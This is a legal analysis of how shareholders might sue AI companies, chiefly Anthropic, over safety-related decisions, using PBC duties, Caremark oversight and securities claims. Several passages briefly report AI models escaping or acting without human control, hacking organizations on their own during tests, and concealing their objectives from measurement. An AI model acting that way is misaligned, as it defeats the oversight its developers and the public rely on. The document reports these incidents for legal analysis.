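On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the key passage from Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No safety incident had prompted the delay. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

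If investors with more than $2 million of stock sued, arguing that the board gave too little weight to their financial interests, they might fail before the court considered the safe harbor. A derivative plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the decision. The delay began in November, so people who bought in that month's public offering may have bought too late.

To show that the directors were uninformed, the investors would need evidence that the board never considered what a delay would cost. Amodei's essay makes that harder to prove. It calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The investors' best evidence would be board papers that discuss security at length but include no estimate of lost sales.

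Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before the board of any AI company approves a launch, the chief financial officer estimate how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, promises to customers and cash. Sharma wants to make sure a company can afford to stop, but the estimate would also be good protection against an investor suit.

A conflict of interest would be hard to find, because Anthropic's founders own billions of dollars of its stock and a costly delay would hurt them too. Their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, reported by ABC News, does not give them a personal stake in a delay, though investors might argue that it makes them care less about the share price than other stockholders do. A director who secretly owned shares in a competitor would have such a stake.

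A waste claim is even less promising, because better security is worth something to stockholders. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, and a thief who copied them could sell the same product without paying to develop it. An ordinary corporation could probably defend a six-week delay on this ground alone. A PBC's directors can also defend a delay they expect to lose money on, if they think it benefits other people enough.

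The current wording of Anthropic's public benefit, "the long-term benefit of humanity", also helps them because it fits a delay better than the earlier wording did. Investors could cite the 2021 charter's phrase, "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026), in favor of building things sooner.

The investors might also struggle to show any loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reports, or roughly $100 billion at the offering-price valuation. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the delay's effect, especially because rumors had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption. Still, the rise would make it awkward to claim damage in court. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that the real test of a public benefit comes when it is costly. This delay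 may not have been costly enough to be much of a test.

### Safety-minded shareholders sue over a release

In the opposite case, Anthropic is the company with the pathogen memo, and the pension fund sues over the hasty release. The fund would first examine how the company decided to release, and Anthropic's board may not have made that decision.

Sharma describes Anthropic's process. Its Frontier Red Team studies whether each new model could help attackers break into computers, and a board committee helps oversee safety. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another officer make the final decision on whether a *Risk Report*, the company's formal assessment of the dangers, is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve the report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its model adds little to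 the risks other companies already create.

The company will probably make that argument in the pension fund's case, because a similar model is already on sale. If the board never approved the Risk Report, the fund has good evidence that the directors were uninformed. If the directors read the report and questioned the safety team before approving it, the fund will probably lose. Because the policy is Anthropic's own, breaking it is not automatically a breach of the directors' duties. But a judge would want to know why they skipped a step the company had told investors about.

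The fund might also argue that the safe harbor doesn't apply if the directors left everything to the chief executive. Section 365(b) protects a director's "decision", and Delaware courts have long held that the business judgment rule does not cover directors who simply failed to act. The directors would answer that they had decided to delegate. No court has considered the fund's argument under section 365(b), and it leads toward a different claim, that the directors failed to oversee the company.

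The fund would have even less chance of enforcing the trust agreement against trustees it thought had approved the report carelessly. Sharma reports that outside stockholders can enforce the agreement, which Anthropic has now published, only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it until the case ends. At a company worth over $1 trillion, very few investors could do this.

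### Which records would matter

The two suits would depend on similar records, though the same document could help different sides.

| What the records show | Investors' suit over the delay | Pension fund's suit over the release |
|---|---|---|
| The board discussed all three interests in detail | Helps the directors | Helps the directors |
| The board saw only one side of the question | Helps the investors, if it never saw the cost of waiting | Helps the fund, if it never saw the danger to outsiders |
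| Staff sent the board a written warning | Helps the directors, who had a reason to wait | Helps the fund if the board ignored it, and the directors if they discussed it |
| An executive kept a warning from the board | Makes little difference | Helps the fund |
| A director had an outside stake | Helps the investors, if it was in a competitor | Helps the fund, if it was in a customer waiting for the model |

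The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) says that becoming a PBC is "not a free pass" and advises boards to keep a clear record of having considered the relevant interests. Greco and Guarnera recommend covering each of the three interests in the minutes and the materials that directors receive. Boards that follow this advice will be harder to sue, even if they don't take the public benefit more seriously.

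The advice may still do some good, because a company that wants convincing minutes about the risk to outsiders has to give its directors some information about that risk, and directors who read it may ask questions. Gibson Dunn warns that merely mentioning each interest won't be enough, because the quality of the discussion matters. A shareholder who obtained the board's papers could compare them with the minutes. If the minutes recorded that the directors had "carefully considered the public benefit", but the papers contained 60 slides on revenue and none on the safety tests, a judge might reasonably doubt that the board was informed.

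Anthropic's next decision on pretraining, due in January 2027, could produce useful evidence of this kind. Amodei has said that the next generation of models needs a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had when it decided on the delay. If training starts on schedule, a shareholder who thinks it is too early would want to know what convinced the directors that the company had met that standard. Her case would be much stronger if they had seen no evidence that it had.

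## Why do suits over shareholders' losses miss harm to outsiders?

A shareholder who wants damages must show both a breach and a loss, and the loss must be the company's or her own. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. When Boeing's shareholders sued its directors, Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, acknowledged that the primary victims were the dead and their families. But the suit concerned what she called the "second wave of harm", the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors lost afterward.

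The shareholders' suit eventually brought Boeing $237.5 million, but the crash victims' families had to bring their own claims. After an AI disaster, the developer's shareholders and the victims would be in much the same positions as Boeing's shareholders and those families. Until a disaster happens, the shareholders might have no loss to sue over.

### How harm to outsiders reaches a shareholder suit

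In *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that whether a suit is derivative or direct depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. In the 737 MAX suit, the answer to both questions was Boeing, so the suit was derivative. The only possible answers are the company and its shareholders, so the test leaves out a hospital that a hacker shut down with an AI model's help.

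Harm to outsiders therefore counts only when it also causes a loss to the company or its shareholders, for example through a fine, a damages award or a fall in the share price. On November 11, 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen filed a derivative suit against 13 directors and officers of Alphabet. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports his allegations that Google trained models on pirated datasets and extracted voiceprints from recordings of speech. The people he says Google wronged are mostly artists, writers and speakers, but the loss in his complaint is the cost to Alphabet of a "tidal wave of litigation", according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

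Rosen can point to a loss because copyright holders can sue AI companies. Other victims may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker, or no law may make the developer liable, and in either case their harm doesn't become a loss to the company.

Direct suits for damages also miss harm to outsiders. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a Meta shareholder's suit over statements about children's safety, partly because the plaintiff had not shown that shareholders lost money, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Proof that children had been hurt would not by itself have shown such a loss.

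### A worked example

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model. The release would add $20 billion to the company's value but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage (the damage multiplied by its probability) is $100 billion, five times the gain.

The release still looks good to shareholders. They have *limited liability*, so they can lose the value of their stock but nobody can make them pay more. At worst, the company pays its whole $1 trillion to the victims and the stock becomes worthless. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $10 billion, which leaves the shareholders $10 billion ahead. The victims would still be short $9 trillion, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $90 billion.

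| Expected gain or loss | Shareholders | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher company value | +$20 billion | None | +$20 billion |
| 1% chance of disaster | −$10 billion | −$90 billion | −$100 billion |
| Total | +$10 billion | −$90 billion | −$80 billion |

A suit for the company's losses has nothing to recover here, because the company expects to gain. The release benefits shareholders as long as the chance of disaster is below 2%, but it benefits everyone taken together only if the chance is below 0.2%. Between those figures, shareholders profit from a decision that does more harm than good.

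The gap arises because the disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for. If the worst case were $500 billion of damage, the company could pay for all of it, and its shareholders would bear the full expected cost if victims won every case they deserved to win, which is an optimistic assumption. If courts held the company liable for only $100 billion of the $10 trillion, its shareholders would expect to gain $19 billion and outsiders to lose $99 billion.

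Some of the other assumptions make the release look worse than it might be. Outsiders get no benefit from the model in this example, but a real model might help them find new drugs or save them time at work. If those benefits were worth more than $90 billion, outsiders would also gain overall. Nobody knows the real probability of disaster, and a board could sincerely believe it was 0.1%. At that probability, the release would be worthwhile overall.

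If the disaster happened, the company would then have a loss, and perhaps a claim against its directors. Any money the directors paid would go first to the bankrupt company's creditors, including the victims. But no group of directors could cover more than a tiny part of $10 trillion, and much of the founders' wealth would be in the company's worthless stock.

### The investor who owned the rest of the market

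The example also assumes that shareholders own nothing except stock in the AI company. Most large investors own shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, and a $10 trillion disaster would hurt many of them. Suppose the AI company's shareholders also owned those companies, and a fifth of the outsiders' $90 billion expected loss fell on them. The shareholders would then expect to lose $18 billion on their other stocks to gain $10 billion on this one.

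James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, relied on this kind of reasoning when he argued that directors should answer for damage to the wider economy. *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (Alexander, 2022) reports that his suit began in October 2022 as a class action. This direct form of suit fit his theory because he did not claim that Meta had lost anything.

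The complaint in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* drew on news reports about Meta's internal research, including a finding that heavier Instagram use worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta's board had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 the company spent $44 billion buying back shares. Institutional investors, who usually diversify, owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded stock. Mark Zuckerberg had about $67.6 billion in Meta alone, and McRitchie argued that this gave him a conflict of interest with everyone else.

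Meta's lawyers replied that its share price had risen and that its charter protected the directors from damages. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster rejected both arguments. McRitchie's claim was that Meta had raised its share price at the economy's expense, and the charter would not protect directors who had pursued the wrong goal in bad faith.

McRitchie lost in April 2024. Laster held that directors serve shareholders as investors in that one company, so they can consider society's interests only as a means to the company's long-term value. For example, they might worry that a company that keeps hurting people will become a pariah and stop making money.

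Laster agreed that businesses imposing costs on other people is a serious problem, but he thought regulation should deal with it. Asking corporate law to do more, he wrote, is "to pick the wrong tool for the job". If Delaware tried to solve the problem through corporate law, companies that disliked the result would incorporate in another state.

He also cited a warning from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that someone who owns shares in every competitor in an industry may gain if the companies all produce less and charge more. In AI, investors who own shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic might welcome a slower race to release new models, which could be safer, but they might also welcome higher prices.

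Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, defends part of McRitchie's view in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). Gordon agrees that courts can't force directors to count damage to shareholders' other investments. But he thinks boards already adapt to diversified investors, and that the business judgment rule protects a board that gives up some profit to avoid hurting others. If he is right, Alphabet's directors could lawfully hold back the model in the example, though no shareholder could make them.

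The legal database Midpage lists no appeal or other later history for *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. In July 2026, Cook quoted the decision as the rule for ordinary corporations, according to Greco and Guarnera.

### Does the balancing duty change the answer?

A PBC's directors must consider harm to outsiders even if it will never cost the company anything. In the worked example, a PBC's board could not ignore the $90 billion just because shareholders would never have to pay it.

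The balancing duty might cover some of the losses that McRitchie wanted Meta to count. If an AI-assisted attack shut down an electricity company, that company would be among those "materially affected by the corporation's conduct", whoever owned its stock. The AI company's directors would have to consider the electricity company's interests, but they would still owe no duty to its shareholders.

But the balancing duty affects what directors must consider more than what a plaintiff can win. The PBC safe harbor would usually protect a board that considered both the $90 billion loss and the $10 billion gain and released the model anyway. Any damages would still compensate the company for its own losses, and the company has no losses in this example.

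### The duty to watch for disaster

Directors of any Delaware corporation are disloyal to it if they knowingly have it break the law, even if doing so is profitable. Laster quoted an earlier judge's statement that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors can also be disloyal if they make no real effort to watch for lawbreaking or disaster.

This *oversight duty* comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision about a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that directors can breach it by failing to set up a reasonable system for getting information about problems, or by having a system and consciously ignoring the information it provides. Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, which Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes as a sustained failure of oversight or a conscious disregard of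 a known risk. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes William Allen, who decided *Caremark*, as calling the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

An oversight claim has some advantages over a balancing claim. Shareholders can bring one at Alphabet or Meta as well as at a PBC. Owning one share should be enough to sue, though a PBC's directors might invoke section 367 by arguing that a complaint about public safety is really a balancing claim. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) notes that an exculpation clause is no defense, because consciously disregarding the need for oversight is disloyal.

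Courts are stricter about *mission-critical* risks, meaning those central to the company's business. In 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so its business depended on food safety, but its board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject.

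Boeing's directors have faced two oversight suits, both before Morgan Zurn. The second came after a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) blew off a Boeing jet in flight in January 2024. Zurn (2026) dismissed that suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, mainly because the board had changed so much since the first suit.

| | Suit over the 737 MAX crashes | Suit over the door plug |
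|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | None | Met at least 23 times in about two and a half years |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular reports | Discussed at every meeting |
| Result | Oversight claim against directors went forward in 2021, then settled | Dismissed in 2026 |

The plaintiffs in the second suit devoted 95 pages to supposed red flags, many of them from reports that the board had received. According to Debevoise, Zurn held that a report is a red flag only if it clearly signals lawbreaking or serious damage to the company and is closely connected to the harm that follows. The directors must also have received the report and consciously ignored it.

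### Is AI safety a central risk?

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* notes that the courts have set no clear standard for what makes a risk mission-critical.

Anthropic and OpenAI are more like Blue Bell than a conglomerate, because nearly everything they sell depends on their models. A model that helped someone kill thousands of people could destroy either company, so it would be odd for a court to treat safety as a side issue for them. The argument is weaker for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

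The companies could answer that successful oversight claims have mostly involved lawbreaking or heavily regulated products, such as food, drugs and aircraft. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from failing to notice lawbreaking. Zurn wrote in the second Boeing case that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized". A board that understood and accepted the 1% chance of disaster in the worked example would have a similar defense.

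New safety statutes could help plaintiffs by turning some unsafe conduct into lawbreaking. If a statute requires a developer to follow its published safety plan, as California's does for the largest developers, directors who learn that staff are skipping a promised test know the company is breaking the law. But a developer can follow a weak plan exactly and still lawfully release a dangerous model.

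Statutes may also help protect directors from suits. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out that legal rules in other fields set a baseline above which directors can expect courts not to treat them as "utter failures". A board that makes sure its company meets every requirement of an AI safety law would have a good defense against most oversight claims, even if the law required too little.

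Because Anthropic and OpenAI already have committees that deal with safety, a plaintiff would probably have to rely on red flags. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by nonprofits against five AI developers, describes many possible red flags, including reports that several companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which models acted without human control. If OpenAI's directors ignored the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, for example, and another agent escaped in the same way, shareholders would have a decent claim over the resulting losses. But the hack is little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, so a court might not treat it as a warning of that danger.

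### Who gains from suing?

The first Boeing settlement shows how little a plaintiff may stand to gain. Boeing had roughly 590 million shares, so $237.5 million came to about 40 cents a share before lawyers' fees. One of the two lead plaintiffs, a Colorado pension fund for firefighters and police officers, had reported owning about 9,165 shares, so its portion of the benefit was worth less than $4,000. Shareholders who did nothing gained the same amount per share, so most small shareholders sensibly leave lawsuits to others.

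In the worked example, a plaintiff who won would lose money. Blocking the release would cost shareholders an expected $10 billion, so a plaintiff with the minimum $2 million of stock, or 0.0002% of the company, would lose about $20,000.

A large diversified fund has a better financial reason to sue, because it might save more on its other investments. Under *McRitchie*, the fund can't claim that directors owe a duty to protect those investments, but if it holds enough PBC stock, it could still bring a balancing claim in order to protect them. The directors might object that the fund wants to lower the company's value and so can't fairly represent its other shareholders, as a derivative plaintiff must.

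Lawyers often have more at stake than their clients, because they usually work for a portion of what they recover. Delaware judges commonly award them between a tenth and a third of the money, depending on how far the case has gone. Judges can also award fees for other results, such as a reform of the board, if these benefit the company or its shareholders. Stopping a profitable release probably would not qualify. A lawyer could argue that shareholders in a PBC benefit when it sticks to its stated purpose, but few firms would finance years of litigation based on a new argument about fees.

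These incentives probably help explain why shareholders have sued over AI and copyright before suing over catastrophic risk. Copyright claims produce legal bills and settlements that a lawyer can add up, and a disaster that has not happened does not. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a suit against Apple's directors that resembles the one against Alphabet.

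Lawyers and directors also have good reasons to settle before a judge rules. The first oversight case to reach trial concerned Facebook's failures to protect users' privacy, and it settled days before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to DLA Piper (2025). Shareholders had sought $8 billion. The court approved a settlement of $190 million, according to MLex's *Delaware court approves $190 million Facebook settlement with shareholders* (2026). Settling removed the lawyers' risk of losing and spared Zuckerberg from testifying, but it left future plaintiffs without a trial judgment to rely on.

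### What a suit can win besides money

A shareholder suit can still protect outsiders if it changes what the company does. An injunction that delays a dangerous release helps everyone the model might have hurt, whether or not they own stock. A settlement can also include reforms that last longer than any single order.

The 2021 Boeing settlement, which the court approved in March 2022, did this. Besides the $237.5 million, Boeing agreed to:

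- create a board committee for aerospace safety, with regular reports to it;
- have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety;
- separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

It is hard to tell how much safer the settlement's reforms made Boeing's planes. They did not prevent another serious manufacturing failure, the door plug blowout, which happened less than two years after the court approved the settlement. The reforms also helped the directors defeat the next suit, because the new committee's records showed that the board was attentive. That tradeoff is mostly fair, because boards would ask for fewer safety reports if courts treated every report as evidence against the directors who received it.

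Records demands can be useful even when a suit fails. Plaintiffs in the door-plug case had to build their complaint from records they obtained under section 220 because Zurn would not let them use documents from a related federal case, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*. The public can learn what plaintiffs find through their complaints and the court's rulings. For instance, the 2021 opinion recounts the plaintiffs' allegation that Boeing's audit committee never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX before regulators grounded it. Regulators, journalists and other investors can act on such information without waiting for a verdict.

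An AI company's shareholders may not have to wait for a catastrophe before seeking similar reforms. Two states have already subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and the cost of answering them is a small loss to the company. Shareholders would still need evidence of bad faith strong enough to make OpenAI want to settle.

If they had it, they could ask for something like Boeing's current practice. Boeing aims to tell its directors about serious safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as is practical. OpenAI did not discover the July hack until days after it happened, according to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits. A settlement could require better monitoring of agents during tests, prompt reports to the board, and a way for safety staff to warn directors without going through the chief executive. In the pathogen example, that last reform would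 have made it much harder for the chief executive to keep the memo from the board.

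## Can investors sue over misleading safety promises?

If a company lies about safety and its share price falls when the truth comes out, federal law lets people who bought the shares sue for their losses. One share is enough, and they don't have to ask the board first. Delaware's PBC safe harbor and exculpation clauses don't protect the directors, because these claims are federal. Alphabet and Meta can face the same claims as Anthropic.

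But these suits concern what a company told investors, not how dangerous its models are.

### Two federal claims

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers a company's *registration statement* for a public offering, which for Anthropic is its S-1, as later amended. A buyer must show that the document, when it took effect, contained a false statement of *material* fact or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

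The buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive her, and usually doesn't have to prove that she read the document. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the *underwriters*, the banks that sell the shares, are liable too unless they investigated reasonably and believed what the document said.

Rule 10b-5, the Securities and Exchange Commission's general rule against fraud, reaches much further. It covers blog posts, interviews and the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. But a private plaintiff has more to prove:

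- **Falsity:** the statement was untrue or misleading when the company made it.
- **Materiality:** a reasonable investor would have cared.
- **Intent:** the speaker knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it.
- **Reliance:** the investor depended on the statement when she traded.
- **Loss causation:** the falsehood caused her loss, and not some other bad news.

Intent is often the hardest element to show at the start, because the complaint must contain facts that make fraud at least as likely as any innocent explanation. Reliance is easier to show for listed stock, because courts presume that the market price reflects what the company has said publicly, so anyone who bought at that price relied indirectly on those statements. OpenAI's investors can't count on that presumption while its shares are unlisted, and Section 11 won't apply to OpenAI until it sells shares to the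 public.

A misleading safety promise can be material even if disaster is unlikely, because the Supreme Court weighs both the probability of an uncertain event and the size of its effect. Only the effect on shareholders counts, not the damage to everyone else. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of disaster cost shareholders an expected $10 billion, which most of them would want to know about.

### Why the share price has to fall

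Section 11 damages equal what the buyer paid, up to the offering price, minus what the shares were worth when she sued or what she sold them for. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, so damages could not exceed about $93.5 billion even if the stock became worthless. Damages are zero while the stock trades above $83.

This can exclude investors with large losses. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Someone who bought at that price was down $22.59 a share by the next day's close of $88.91, but had no Section 11 damages.

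Damages under Rule 10b-5 are based on the fall in share price caused by the truth coming out. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not by itself a loss, since the buyer might resell at the same inflated price. Congress also caps damages at the difference between what the buyer paid and the average price over the 90 days after the correction.

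Suppose Anthropic's stock is at $90 when investors learn that a safety claim in the registration statement was false. The table assumes that this news causes the entire drop in the stock price and that the price doesn't change afterward.

| Buyer | New price | Most she could get under Section 11 | Most she could get under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid $83 in the offering | $85 | Nothing | Nothing |
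| Paid $111.50 on the first day | $85 | Nothing | $5 a share |
| Paid $83 in the offering | $60 | $23 a share | $23 a share |
| Paid $111.50 on the first day | $60 | $23 a share | $30 a share |

A buyer can't collect twice for the same loss.

Investors have no damages to sue for if the share price doesn't fall. Anthropic's registration statement took effect on November 18, and the company announced a six-week training delay on November 30. If it had already decided on the delay by November 18, an investor might have argued that the statement should have disclosed it. But the shares rose on the news, so the investor would have had no damages.

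The same rule could defeat a suit over a dangerous shortcut. If investors learned that a company had skipped a biosecurity test to beat a competitor, some would worry about lawsuits and sell, but others might be pleased that the product was out early. The law compensates investors for being misled only to the extent that the share price falls when the truth comes out.

Even when a company's stock price plainly fell, damages can be hard to calculate. Boeing's investors say the company overstated its commitment to safety before the door plug blowout. A federal appeals court ruled in July 2026 that the investors could not yet sue as a class, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), a midyear report produced with Stanford Law School. The investors' expert had listed possible ways to calculate how much the alleged falsehoods had inflated the stock, but had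 not chosen one. An AI company's investors would have much the same difficulty putting a dollar value on a general reputation for being careful.

### Tracing shares and running out of time

A Section 11 plaintiff must also show that her own shares came from the offering. Cornerstone Research reports that in March 2026, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim against Barclays because the investors couldn't show this.

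People who bought directly from the underwriters can easily show that their shares came from the offering. This gets harder once other shares reach the market, which happened quickly at Anthropic. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, disclosed that on November 27 he exercised options on 830,000 shares and sold them for about $90 to $92 each (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). Those shares didn't come from the offering, and someone who bought on the exchange that day can't readily tell whether her shares did. Even 830,000 shares among more than a billion could matter, because one appeals court has rejected Section 11 claims although more than 99% of the shares in the market came from the offering.

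Section 11 also has a final deadline of three years after the offering. For Anthropic's offering, that deadline is November 2029, even if no one has discovered the falsehood by then. Rule 10b-5 allows up to five years from the violation. If a lie about safety is revealed only by a disaster in the 2030s, both deadlines could easily have passed.

### Which safety statements can support a claim?

Courts separate statements that someone could check from statements of attitude. The first four examples below are invented, and the last paraphrases Anthropic's mission.

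| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release" | A fact. It can support a claim if nobody ran the test |
| "Our filters block requests for help making pathogens" | A fact. It can support a claim if the filters were off, or the company knew they rarely worked |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | An opinion. It can support a claim if the company didn't believe it, or hid facts that undercut it |
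| "We expect to finish outside testing by June" | A forecast. Specific warnings usually protect it |
| "We develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Too vague to support a claim |

In 2025, a federal judge in New York let investors pursue a Section 11 claim over a specific statement about AI. GigaCloud, which runs an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, had told investors in its public offering that it used AI in its logistics, and the investors alleged that it didn't. That statement was about capability. The best example about safety comes from coal mining. Massey Energy had reported low injury rates before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. Investors alleged that the rates were false, a judge refused to dismiss their case, and it settled for $265 million.

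Alphabet's investors had less success with vague statements. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the company's general commitments to privacy were too vague to support a claim over a flaw that had exposed data from users of its Google+ social network. Anthropic's mission is at least as vague, and no reasonable investor would treat it as a report on the company's testing.

A mission statement could still be useful as evidence. If a company presents caution as a reason to invest, it can't easily argue that a false claim about a safety test was too trivial to matter. The mission can also affect how investors understand a more specific statement. "Our safety committee approved this release" might be a routine remark from a furniture company, but from an AI company that says it puts safety first, it would lead investors to think the committee had looked at the dangers.

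In the pathogen example, suppose the company publishes a report saying its safety team supported the release. The team's memo asking for three more months would show the statement was false. If the chief executive had read the memo before approving the report, that would also be strong evidence of intent. But the share price rose in the week after the release, so investors would still have to wait for it to fall before suing.

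### What Anthropic told its investors

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk disclosures in a filing of roughly 300 pages. The disclosures are unusually frank, and many of them would make a later suit harder.

Anthropic's statements about its mission were mostly aspirational. ABC News reported that the company told investors it strives to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI. An investor would find it very hard to prove that the company wasn't trying to do this.

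The company was more concrete about catastrophe. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company also said that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It added that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

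Anthropic also told investors that insurance might not cover a disaster because any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack "sufficient capacity" for the harm.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, which could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. An investor who later complained that this caution had reduced her returns would have trouble claiming that the company had not disclosed the risk.

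Anthropic amended the filing on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a new warning that internal estimates "indicate that we may imminently meet" the Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This means Anthropic's models might soon speed up AI research enough to trigger extra safety rules. This warning is probably the easiest of them all to check, because the company either had or hadn't reached that point by November 18, when the Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration statement effective.

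### Did the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks so. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He seems to mean the passage that begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers".

Some people at the company have been much blunter. Shortly before the filing, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%. The State of AI quotes him as saying that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Nolan, Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

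An investor could argue that "concerns have been raised" is a half-truth when the chief executive thinks the chance is at least one in ten. The criticism of the drafting is reasonable, but a lawsuit based on it would be weak. Amodei and Hubinger gave their estimates in public, so the market price presumably already reflected them, and Section 11 bars recovery by a buyer who knew the truth. The estimates are also personal opinions about an uncertain future. An internal document would be much better evidence, for example one showing that the company had measured a particular danger and left the result out.

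### How a warning protects the company, and when it doesn't

A frank warning makes it hard to argue that the company hid a risk. It also weakens loss causation, because if the share price falls after an AI-assisted attack, the company can say that investors knowingly accepted that danger. Frank warnings can still hurt a company outside securities law. The nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November 2026 have used Anthropic's warnings against it.

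A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Investors won on this point in the Alphabet case. Alphabet's managers knew about the Google+ flaw in 2018, but the company said in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let that claim proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, is more forgiving of routine warnings. In May 2026 it rejected a suit against the clothing company Gap, which had warned that it might misjudge demand while it was already discounting unsold plus-size clothes. According to Cornerstone Research, the court distinguished risks found throughout an industry from more discrete or event-driven ones. All clothing retailers sometimes misjudge demand, but a model evading its developer's controls seems much more like a discrete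 event, so the Gap decision might not help an AI company much.

By these standards, "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" is careful wording because it discloses that the safeguards have already failed. Other passages are more open to challenge. Nolan reports a warning that Anthropic's ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. The word "may" would be a problem if staff had already told management that this ability had declined.

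ABC News also quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently", alongside a headline about Anthropic models that hacked three organizations on their own during tests. An investor might argue that the warning was misleading because the risk had already come true, but a court would probably find that it misled no one, since Anthropic disclosed the hacks itself.

### Why the protection for forecasts doesn't cover the offering

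In 1995, Congress gave companies protection for forecasts. A listed company is generally not liable to private plaintiffs for a forecast that turns out wrong if it labeled the forecast as one and added meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, the plaintiff must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Tesla relied partly on this protection in 2024, when a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over its promises about self-driving software.

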